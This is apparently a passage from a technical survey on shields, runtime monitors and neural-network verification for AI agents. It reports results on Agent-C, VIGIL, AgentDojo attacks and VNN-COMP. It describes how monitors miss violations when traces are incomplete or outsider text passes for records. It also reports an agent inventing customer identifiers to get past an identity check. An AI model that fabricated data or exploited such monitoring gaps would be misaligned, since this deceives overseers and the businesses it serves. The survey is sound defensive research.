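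SC² attaches a counter to each state for every probability that the formula mentions. The counter records the probability of success that the agent still has to deliver. The four-step example needs only one counter, which starts at 0.9, the required probability of avoiding disaster. Each time the agent acts, it sets a new counter for every possible next state, and the average of the new counters, weighted by their probabilities, must be at least as high as the old counter. Disaster always counts as 0. The agent then has these options, among others:

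- If it takes A, the counter can stay at 0.9.
- If it takes B, the counter after survival must be 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The agent can then never take B again.
- If it chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, it survives this step with probability 0.95, so it can continue with a counter of about 0.947.

The shield in SC² restricts the agent's action probabilities. It also rejects counters that no policy could achieve. In the coin-toss example, the agent has to set the counters for left and right before the toss, which gives the shield the information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack.

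Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the method runs satisfies the specification, including during training. They also proved that the best policy under SC² earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the specification. Both results require a correct MDP and knowledge of the current state.

### When the true state is uncertain

A deployed shield often gets the current state from a learned detector, and Könighofer and colleagues concede that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

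Scarbro and colleagues address this with conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers. It uses labelled calibration images to work out how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Suppose a camera on a taxiing aircraft cannot distinguish "slightly left of the centre line" from "on the centre line". Going straight may be safe in both states, so the shield permits it. If the set contains both "about to leave the taxiway on the left" and "about to leave it on the right", there may be no action that is safe in both, in which case the shield forbids every action and the aircraft is stuck.

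The 99 per cent applies to a single image. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability that the set contains the true state at all of 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If errors are independent, the designer would need about 99.99 per cent accuracy at each step for a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. Independence is doubtful, since successive camera images look alike. If errors cluster, more runs will be free of them. But without any assumption about how errors are related, 99 per cent accuracy per step could still mean one error in every run of 100 steps. An error need not cause an accident, because the chosen action may also be safe in the true state.

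Conformal prediction also assumes that the calibration images are representative of those the system will encounter, but the shield changes what the aircraft does and therefore what its camera records. Scarbro and colleagues left guarantees for single steps and whole runs under imperfect perception to future work. Their bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ covers only agents that always perceive the true state.

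They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft. A network assigned each camera image to one of 15 states, each combining one of five distances from the centre line with one of three headings. A model checker then calculated how likely the robot was to fail or get stuck within 30 steps, using a table of the network's measured errors in place of the camera. Higher coverage made failures rarer but made the robot get stuck more often. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that relied on the network's single answer, but at 99 per cent or more it got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish than with that shield.

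### Using the history of observations

A conformal shield uses only the latest image, while the shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses earlier ones. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of the state itself, and the state determines the probability of each observation. The agent can calculate a belief (a probability for each state) from its observations and actions so far.

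Designers have to estimate the observation probabilities from labelled images. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use an interval for each probability, and make the intervals wide enough to contain all the true values with a chosen confidence λ. This produces a range of possible beliefs. The shield permits an action only if every belief in the range gives a probability of at least β that a shield with perfect perception would permit it.

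Their numerical example fits the warehouse vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's probability that the aisle is clear is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the detector now reports "clear". It gives this report with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the aisle is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if a person is in it. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability that the aisle is clear is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

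and the highest is about 0.87. If driving is safe only in a clear aisle, the shield permits it when β is 0.5 and forbids it when β is 0.6.

Scarbro and Mangal proved that, with a confidence of at least λ in the labelled data, the system stays safe for *H* steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^*H*. Here γ is a lower bound on the probability that an action permitted by a shield with perfect perception keeps the system within the safe states for one step. Even if γ is 1, the guaranteed probability falls to 36 per cent after 20 steps with β = 0.95, and to 37 per cent after 100 steps with β = 0.99, so the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. In a taxiing benchmark with β = 0.95, the system avoided failure in 66 per cent of 20-step runs, well above the guaranteed 36.

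The table shows results from 200 simulated runs per setting, with each shield at the value of β that gave the fewest failures. The simpler shield uses a single estimate of each observation probability instead of an interval.

| Benchmark | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 16 states | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, 16 states | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
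| Avoiding obstacles, 50 states | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 states | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The intervals reduced failures in both benchmarks, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed, and four-fifths of the obstacle runs got stuck. The obstacle benchmark is especially hard because its 50 states produce only three different observations. In a pole-balancing benchmark where the observation almost identifies the state, every shield could complete at least 97 per cent of the runs. A better detector may therefore help more than a more elaborate shield.

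Other shields that allow for perception errors got stuck even more often. On a separate set of taxiing data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, while the interval shield failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. An earlier shield by Carr and colleagues ignores probabilities and considers every state that the observations haven't ruled out. In the taxiing benchmark it blocked almost every run from the start, because it treats a state with a probability of 0.0001 the same as one with 0.49.

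Getting stuck may be acceptable for a passively safe system. Any other system needs a fallback action with its own safety argument.

### How large the model can be

The interval shield was practical for the models with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344. Shields that take the current state as given can handle much larger models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applied SC² to a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states. TempestPy represents every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer say this still restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The corridor of ten cells from the model-checking example has two billion states with just eight people in it.

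Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out features that don't affect safety. The Pac-Man model leaves out the coins because each one would double the number of states. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination. But somebody has to check that such features are irrelevant. If cold weather drains the battery and the specification forbids running out of power, the temperature has to stay in the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes another approach, which splits a POMDP into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

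All these methods need a model of the environment, whereas a runtime monitor can work without one. If nobody can write the model by hand, a program can learn it from observed transitions, with a margin of uncertainty around each probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which too few observations left these margins too wide for any shield to meet the required probability of safety.

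## Runtime monitors, which check actions as they happen

A runtime monitor compares the trace so far with a specification and may block the next action. Unlike a shield, it needs no description of how the world can respond. Engineers can therefore use one for an agent that deals with customers, even though nobody can model everything a customer might do.

Without a model, however, a monitor cannot detect a dead end in advance. Suppose a monitor for the hot-water tank, whose valve must keep each new setting for three seconds, enforces only the rule "the level never exceeds 100 litres". At 95 litres, the agent asks to open the valve, and the monitor permits this because nothing has violated the rule. The level may then reach 101 litres before the agent can close the valve, and the monitor can only report the overflow. The monitor could easily enforce the rule "never open the valve above 94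 litres" instead, but somebody has to work out the number 94, which takes the same knowledge of the valve and the flow rates that a shield's model contains.

### A monitor for refunds

Suppose a shop lets a software agent make refunds, but only after a manager has approved them. The specification is "no refund without earlier approval of the same order". In the notation of the platoon's lane-change property, this is

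¬*refund*(*o*) W *approve*(*o*), for every order *o*.

A program can compile this formula into a small automaton, a machine with a few states that reads one event at a time. Each order has its own copy, with three states:

- **Unapproved** is the starting state. An approval of this order leads to "approved", and a refund of it leads to "violated". Other events change nothing.
- **Approved** is permanent, whatever happens next.
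- **Violated** is permanent too.

The table follows one order in each of two runs.

| Step | First run | Order 17 afterwards | Second run | Order 18 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | Unapproved | Look up order 18 | Unapproved |
| 2 | Approve order 17 | Approved | Approve order 17 | Unapproved |
| 3 | Refund order 17 | Approved | Refund order 18 | Violated |

The monitor computes the new state before the refund goes through, so it permits the refund in the first run and blocks it in the second. It only has to store which orders have an approval, and each check is a single lookup, however long the trace is. The automaton enforces only the formula, which doesn't limit the number of refunds, so after one approval the agent can refund order 17 twice.

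If the monitor received only the event names, without the order numbers, both runs would read "look up, approve, refund", and the monitor would have to permit both refunds or block both. More generally, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that if two traces look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can answer correctly for both.

The designer also has to decide what state order 18 should be in after the block. If it stays in the state "violated", the monitor will block the refund even after the manager approves it. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. If only completed refunds change the state, order 18 is still unapproved, and a later approval allows the refund. A second monitor can record the attempt for auditors.

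Blocking prevents every violation only if every refund passes through the monitor, the monitor rejects every call that would break the rule, and a call does not run when the monitor rejects it, crashes, or takes too long. Ferrando adds that checks and actions must alternate. Suppose a rule allows one refund per order, and the agent sends two refund calls for order 17 at the same time. If the monitor checks both before either has run, it finds no earlier refund and permits both.

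### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor can return one of three verdicts on the trace so far. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the specification and "false" if every possible continuation violates it. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known."

| Specification | Can a finite trace settle that it is true? | Can a finite trace settle that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
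| The agent never deletes a file | No | Yes, at the first deletion |
| The agent eventually replies | Yes, at the first reply | No |
| The agent replies within ten steps | Yes | Yes |
| The agent makes backups infinitely often | No | No |

The last specification has the form G F *p*, which means that at every step, *p* is true now or will be true later. After any finite trace, the agent might make a backup at every later step, which satisfies the specification, or never make another one, which violates it. A definite verdict would be wrong about one of these continuations, so the monitor must always output "not yet known". Researchers call a specification monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict, so G F *p* is not monitorable.

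Most software agents work in sessions that end, and by then each rule has been either satisfied or violated. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile formulas about finite traces into automata that check an agent's actions. Their method divides "not yet known" into two verdicts, according to whether the specification would be satisfied if the session ended now. Under the rule "every complaint eventually gets a reply", a waiting complaint makes the verdict a provisional violation, which a reply can still repair. If the session ends without a reply, the violation becomes permanent, and the monitor can report it but can no longer block anything.

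### What a monitor can enforce

To enforce a specification, a monitor has to act on its verdicts, most simply by halting the agent. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider, who also defined safety and liveness with Alpern, proved that a monitor limited to halting the agent can enforce only safety properties.

First, the monitor observes only one run, so the specification must apply to each run by itself. This excludes many rules about keeping secrets. Whether an agent's answers reveal that someone is a customer depends on what the agent would have answered if that person were not one, and the monitor never observes that run.

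Second, the monitor has no access to the agent's future actions, and the agent might stop at any time. Suppose the rule is that the agent must email the customer after every refund. Just after a refund, the run violates the rule until the agent sends the email. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may stop without sending it. If the monitor halts the agent before the refund, it also prevents runs in which the email would have followed. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if every beginning of an acceptable run is itself acceptable.

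Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it has to do so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

Safety properties combine well. Ruling out more runs can never violate a safety property, so engineers can run several monitors side by side and enforce all their rules at once. But the combined rules may leave the agent little or nothing it can do.

Halting does not enforce every safety property either. "The customer receives an email within 24 hours of the refund" is a safety property because it has a deadline. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the agent, because time keeps passing and a halted agent won't send the email. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

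Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an action the agent attempts or insert one on its behalf. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always satisfies the specification, and transparent, meaning that a run that already satisfies the specification remains equivalent to the original.

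An edit automaton can enforce the rule about refunds and emails. When the agent attempts a refund, the monitor holds it back until the agent tries to send the email, then releases the refund followed by the email. If the agent never tries to send the email, the monitor never releases the refund, so the rule is satisfied either way. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce the safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

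This proof assumes that the agent's sequence of actions doesn't depend on the monitor. A real agent may wait for confirmation of the refund before it writes the email. If the monitor is holding back the refund, the confirmation never arrives, and the agent and the monitor wait for each other. In that case, it would be better for the monitor to let the refund through, insert a standard email of its own, and suppress any later email from the agent as a duplicate. Whether the result is equivalent to the original run then depends on whether the shop accepts the standard email as a substitute.

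### Checking tool calls with a solver

Many language-model agents act through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function, such as `refund`, along with its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. Each call is a definite event that a monitor can check, even though nobody can read rules in the model's parameters.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a monitor called Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver. The designer writes rules about the order of calls and about their arguments. One rule for a shop's agent states that before the agent fetches the details of an order, it must have looked up the customer by email address. The lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database. It then handles each call as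 follows:

1. The model writes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a formula.
3. The solver Z3 determines whether any continuation of this trace satisfies the rules. If so, the call runs.
4. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. When the retries run out, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error.

Agent-C therefore blocks a call if it would make the verdict "false" or if the solver, Z3, finds no answer within two minutes, and allows it otherwise.

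Since the solver considers all the rules together, it can detect a dead end that the rules themselves create. Suppose one rule requires the agent to refund every order it cancels, and another forbids any refund of order 17. If the agent tries to cancel order 17, Agent-C blocks it because no continuation satisfies both rules. If the second rule instead forbids refunds without a manager's approval, Agent-C permits the cancellation, because it only checks that some continuation satisfies the rules, and the manager might approve. If the manager then refuses, the agent can no longer satisfy both rules. A strict shield checks that the agent can comply however the manager responds, so if its model included a possible refusal, it would forbid the cancellation until the manager had approved the refund.

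Kamath and colleagues proved that adding a call returned by Agent-C to a compliant trace keeps it compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. But a run can also end with an error if the model stops before making a required call. Agent-C can't force the model to make that call, so for rules of the form "after this, do that", the guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

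### Is Agent-C inside the agent?

Agent-C looks like logic in the agent because its rules take effect while the model is writing. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, it can delete a forbidden call from the output and have the model continue from the point before the call. It lacks this control over models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-5, so it waits for a complete call and, if the call is forbidden, sends the whole prompt again.

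The proof covers both versions because it depends only on checking each call before it runs. Kamath and colleagues tested both with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to see what the closer control adds. Conformance, the share of runs without a violation, was 100 per cent in each case. Deleting and continuing raised the share of retail tasks the agent completed from 36.5 to 42.1 per cent and saved a lot of computation.

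Agent-C belongs with the shields by the three questions that sort such designs. A solver outside the learned component evaluates the formulas at every call, and the model cannot override the result as long as every call passes through Agent-C. The model doesn't need to understand the rules or even receive them. If "the agent" means the whole system, including the solver, then the formulas are in the agent, but the guarantee still doesn't come from the model.

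### Results with GPT-5

The tests used τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written rules. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table gives their results for GPT-5.

| Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
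|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Overall, as reported | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The overall conformance figures also cover 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. The overall success figures are higher than the task-weighted average of the separate results, but that average still rises from about 61 per cent without Agent-C to 64 per cent with it.

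An agent can succeed more often when a monitor restricts it, partly because a task counts as failed if the agent breaks a rule while completing it. If Agent-C blocks a forbidden call, GPT-5 can still find a permitted way to finish. The effect was larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B conformed in only 37.7 per cent of retail tasks without a monitor, and Agent-C raised its success from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent. The checks and retries made its runs about 44 per cent longer on average.

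The 100 per cent conformance is what the proof predicts, so it confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't show that the formulas match the company's written rules or that their symbols mean what they should. For example, some rules require the customer's explicit consent. To record it, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, which only adds an entry to the trace. If the model calls this tool before the customer has agreed, the formula is satisfied but the written rule is broken. Ferrando warns that a model's statement that somebody has approved an action doesn't establish that anybody has.

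### Simpler rules and rules from documents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For instance, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the user has to confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. Stopping the agent makes AgentSpec a halting monitor, and carrying out a different action gives it some of the power of an edit automaton. Re-examination returns the decision to a learned component, so such a rule guarantees only that the re-examination takes place.

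AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, and its checks took only milliseconds. It is less suited to rules about long sequences of calls. When Kamath and colleagues wrote τ-bench's rules in AgentSpec, the three Qwen3 models they tested followed the rules in about 82 per cent of runs on average.

Designers can write the rules for both systems by hand or have a language model draft them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written rules into formulas for Agent-C, and Qwen3-8B then followed the rules and completed its tasks as often as it did with handwritten formulas. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this translation part of the monitoring system. It starts from the documents that come with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A language model translates the rules in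 these documents into formulas, and Z3 checks the agent's trace against them. VIGIL can tie a rule to a particular object. If a skill's document requires the agent to validate every motion estimate before using it, VIGIL checks that the agent has validated the estimate it is about to use, not some other file.

On 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without, VIGIL detected 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. AgentSpec detected 34 violations. VIGIL's mistakes came from its inputs, not from the solver. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the trace contained only one event, "run script". VIGIL treats anything missing from the trace as not having happened, which is sound only if the trace is complete. One false alarm arose because the language model had translated a rule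 about bulk calendar changes as a rule about all calendar changes.

### Monitors on recorded runs

A monitor also needs the trace to contain the events that its rules mention. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded runs from existing collections. They wrote five general rules in first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular objects and people as well as to the order of events. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. They then checked the recordings with MonPoly, an established monitoring program.

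In AgentDojo, a collection of runs with and without attacks on the agent, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the runs in which an attack had succeeded. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. In a second collection, of attacks only, they flagged 347 of 483 runs, or 71.8 per cent. Two other monitoring programs, one of them built on a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 runs, so faulty software is unlikely to explain the errors.

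Missing approvals were the main cause of the false alarms. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn in which to approve what the agent proposes. If *approved* is never true, the rule "no payment without earlier approval" forbids every payment, and temporal logic adds nothing to a simple list of forbidden actions. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the first change to the data in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the customer and the agent take turns. None of the collections with attacks recorded event times either, so they could not be used to test a rule such as "consent no more than 24 hours old".

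More specific rules worked better where the trace did contain useful history. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about approved payments with one that raises an alarm only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier records. False alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The sample had only 25 harmless banking runs, but pooling runs from all the recorded models confirmed that the new rule reduces false alarms.

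Such a rule is reliable only if the trace is accurate, and text from an outsider can end up in the trace and pass for an account record. When the researchers counted only answers to the agent's own lookups as account records, outsiders' text no longer passed for one in their tests, and neither detection nor false alarms changed.

All these figures come from replaying old runs. An alarm on a harmless run means that a monitor would have interrupted the agent, but the task might still have succeeded, because the agent could have asked for approval and carried on.

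### What happens after a refusal

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) did let agents respond to refusals in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In a third of the episodes, the model acted without supervision. In the others, a verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back with a criticism. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal monitor, and it had the company's written rules in only half of the supervised episodes. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

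| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without the written rules | Verifier with the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5 per cent in all but one setting, and with the verifier the agent processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (pieces of text). This is the "tax" in the paper's title. Agents rarely recovered after a refusal. In retail tasks, at most about one in six episodes with a refusal ended in success, safe or not.

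The design also couldn't provide any guarantee, because if the verifier refused three proposals in a row, the last one ran anyway. But this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 supervised episodes. When Sah and colleagues counted these episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by only one, so this gap explains little of the low scores.

The study shows that these two models completed few tasks safely even with a prompted verifier, which was expensive. It doesn't show that the verifier caused the low scores, because safe success was only 0 to 2.6 per cent without one. The study also didn't test formal monitors. With Agent-C, which uses a solver, the similarly small Qwen3-8B completed 42.1 per cent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 11.3 per cent when unsupervised. The two studies used different models, simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so they can't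 establish how much of the difference between their results is due to the solver. But they show that blocking a small model's calls doesn't inevitably lead to low safe success.

A verifier's measured interception rate depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in retail tasks. Yet in 93.7 per cent of the model's retail episodes, the auditing program found an invented identifier, such as a made-up customer name and postcode that the agent used to get past the identity check. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier failed to classify most invented identifiers as violations. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text cannot easily track where an identifier came from.

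As a remedy, they propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session, but they haven't tested it. This rule has the same form as "no refund without earlier approval of the same order", so a small automaton for each identifier could enforce it.

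## Proving a trained network safe before it is used

Shields and monitors check a network's actions while the system runs, whereas a network verifier analyses the network's parameters before anyone uses it. The verifier tries to determine whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region. For the warehouse vehicle, the inputs might be its speed and the distance to the nearest person, and the condition might be that the network brakes whenever that distance is under 3 metres. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all.

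### A network with two units

Most verifiers are built for rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their sum or zero, whichever is larger. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*y* = *a* − *b*

When *x* is at most 0.5, *b* is zero and *y* equals *x*. Above that, *b* grows as fast as *a*, so *y* stays at 0.5. The output's true range is therefore 0 to 0.5. Suppose a verifier has to prove that *y* is at most 0.6.

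The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and highest value for each unit. Here *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose, because an output of 1 would require *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and no single *x* produces both.

Splitting the inputs at 0.5 helps with one half. For *x* up to 0.5, *a* is at most 0.5 and *b* is zero, so *y* is at most 0.5. For *x* above 0.5, intervals still allow *y* to reach 1, because they ignore the fact that *a* and *b* depend on the same input. The verifier can keep track of this with linear expressions. In the upper half, *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* − 0.5, so

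*y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both halves satisfy the condition, which proves it for every *x*.

Intervals alone would also succeed if the verifier cut the upper half into five pieces of width 0.1. But with five inputs, each cut into ten pieces, the verifier would already have 100,000 boxes to check.

### Bounds, branches and solvers

Passing such bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. The better versions use linear expressions, but a ReLU that may be either on or off has no single linear expression, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For *b* over the whole range of *x*, one correct lower line is *b* ≥ 0, which gives only *y* ≤ 1. Another is *b* ≥ *x* − 0.5, which gives *y* ≤ 0.5 and proves the condition without any split. Because the choice of line can decide whether the proof succeeds, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, optimises its bounds by gradient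 ascent. In a large network, however, the errors from many undecided ReLUs add up, and even the best lines may be too loose to prove the condition.

The verifier then uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, either by dividing the input region or by considering "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" separately. It drops every case that the bounds now prove and splits the rest again. Meanwhile, it looks for an actual input that violates the condition. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the input, and linear programming can settle the case exactly. However, *n* undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

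An SMT solver can attack the same problem by looking for a violation. For the small network, the query is

0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, *a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5), *y* = *a* − *b*, *y* > 0.6,

and the answer "unsat" proves the condition. A general-purpose solver has to rewrite each ReLU as "either on or off" and may end up trying every combination. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that postpones these choices. It lets the ReLU equations be wrong for a while, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. On the networks they tested, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

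### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified gaps in that proof and repaired them.

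A list of which units are on and which are off is enough to check quickly whether a violating input fits that list. Once the list is fixed, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can quickly find such an input or show that there is none. The original proof used the input itself instead of the list, without showing that some violating input can be written with a reasonable number of digits.

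For the other half, one builds a network that encodes a logical puzzle known to be NP-complete. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", and the task is to make them all true. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not *r*" becomes 1 − *r*. A clause with parts *u*, *v* and *w* then becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − *u* − *v* − *w*),

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and the sum can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle.

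This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. At *p* = 0.5, the clauses "*p* or *p* or *p*" and "not *p* or not *p* or not *p*" both equal 1, although they contradict each other. The network needs extra units to exclude such values, and this part of the proof also needed repair.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that limits the number of on-off combinations to try. But these are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network.

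### From aircraft networks to VNN-COMP 2026

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and selects either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

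Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft was harder to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, Katz and colleagues could not rule out that a rounding error had produced a false proof.

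Three verifiers now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems in an annual competition with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers run each tool on rented computers of equal cost. Before time runs out, the tool has to prove that the network meets a given condition or produce an input that violates it. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

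The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Almost a third of the problems came from a single set with very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that set and 91 per cent of the rest.

| Networks | Parameters | Region of inputs in each problem | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
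|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence | 20 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one image | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Slight changes to one image | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
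| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel of one image | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner solved all 18 problems for it. The vision transformers, which the problem setters had cut down to two or three layers, are about 2,000 times smaller. They were much harder, partly because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs and partly because the setters had removed the easy problems.

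Large language models are transformers too, and the largest ones with public weights have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. The input regions would also have to be much larger, because a useful guarantee would cover a wide variety of prompts, whereas the image proofs cover barely visible changes to one picture. The set of sentence classifiers avoids both difficulties. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier examines only a small network that comes after it, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. The proof about the small network therefore doesn't protect against the language model giving a dangerous sentence the wrong numbers.

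### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which included answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes in part to a last-minute bug in how the tool wrote counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and Vibecheck had none. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, in a set designed to expose unreliable tools, where some conditions have violations that were deliberately made hard to find.

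These counts may miss false proofs. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the condition. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof earns full marks. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the problem-setters had already removed the images for which they could find one, so this set is a weak test of whether a proof is right. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Its 200 proofs may be a real advance or a mistake, and the score doesn't show which. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

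Rounding also remains a problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and two computers may round differently. If the exact network only barely satisfies a condition on some input, the deployed network might violate it.

### From one decision to an unlimited run

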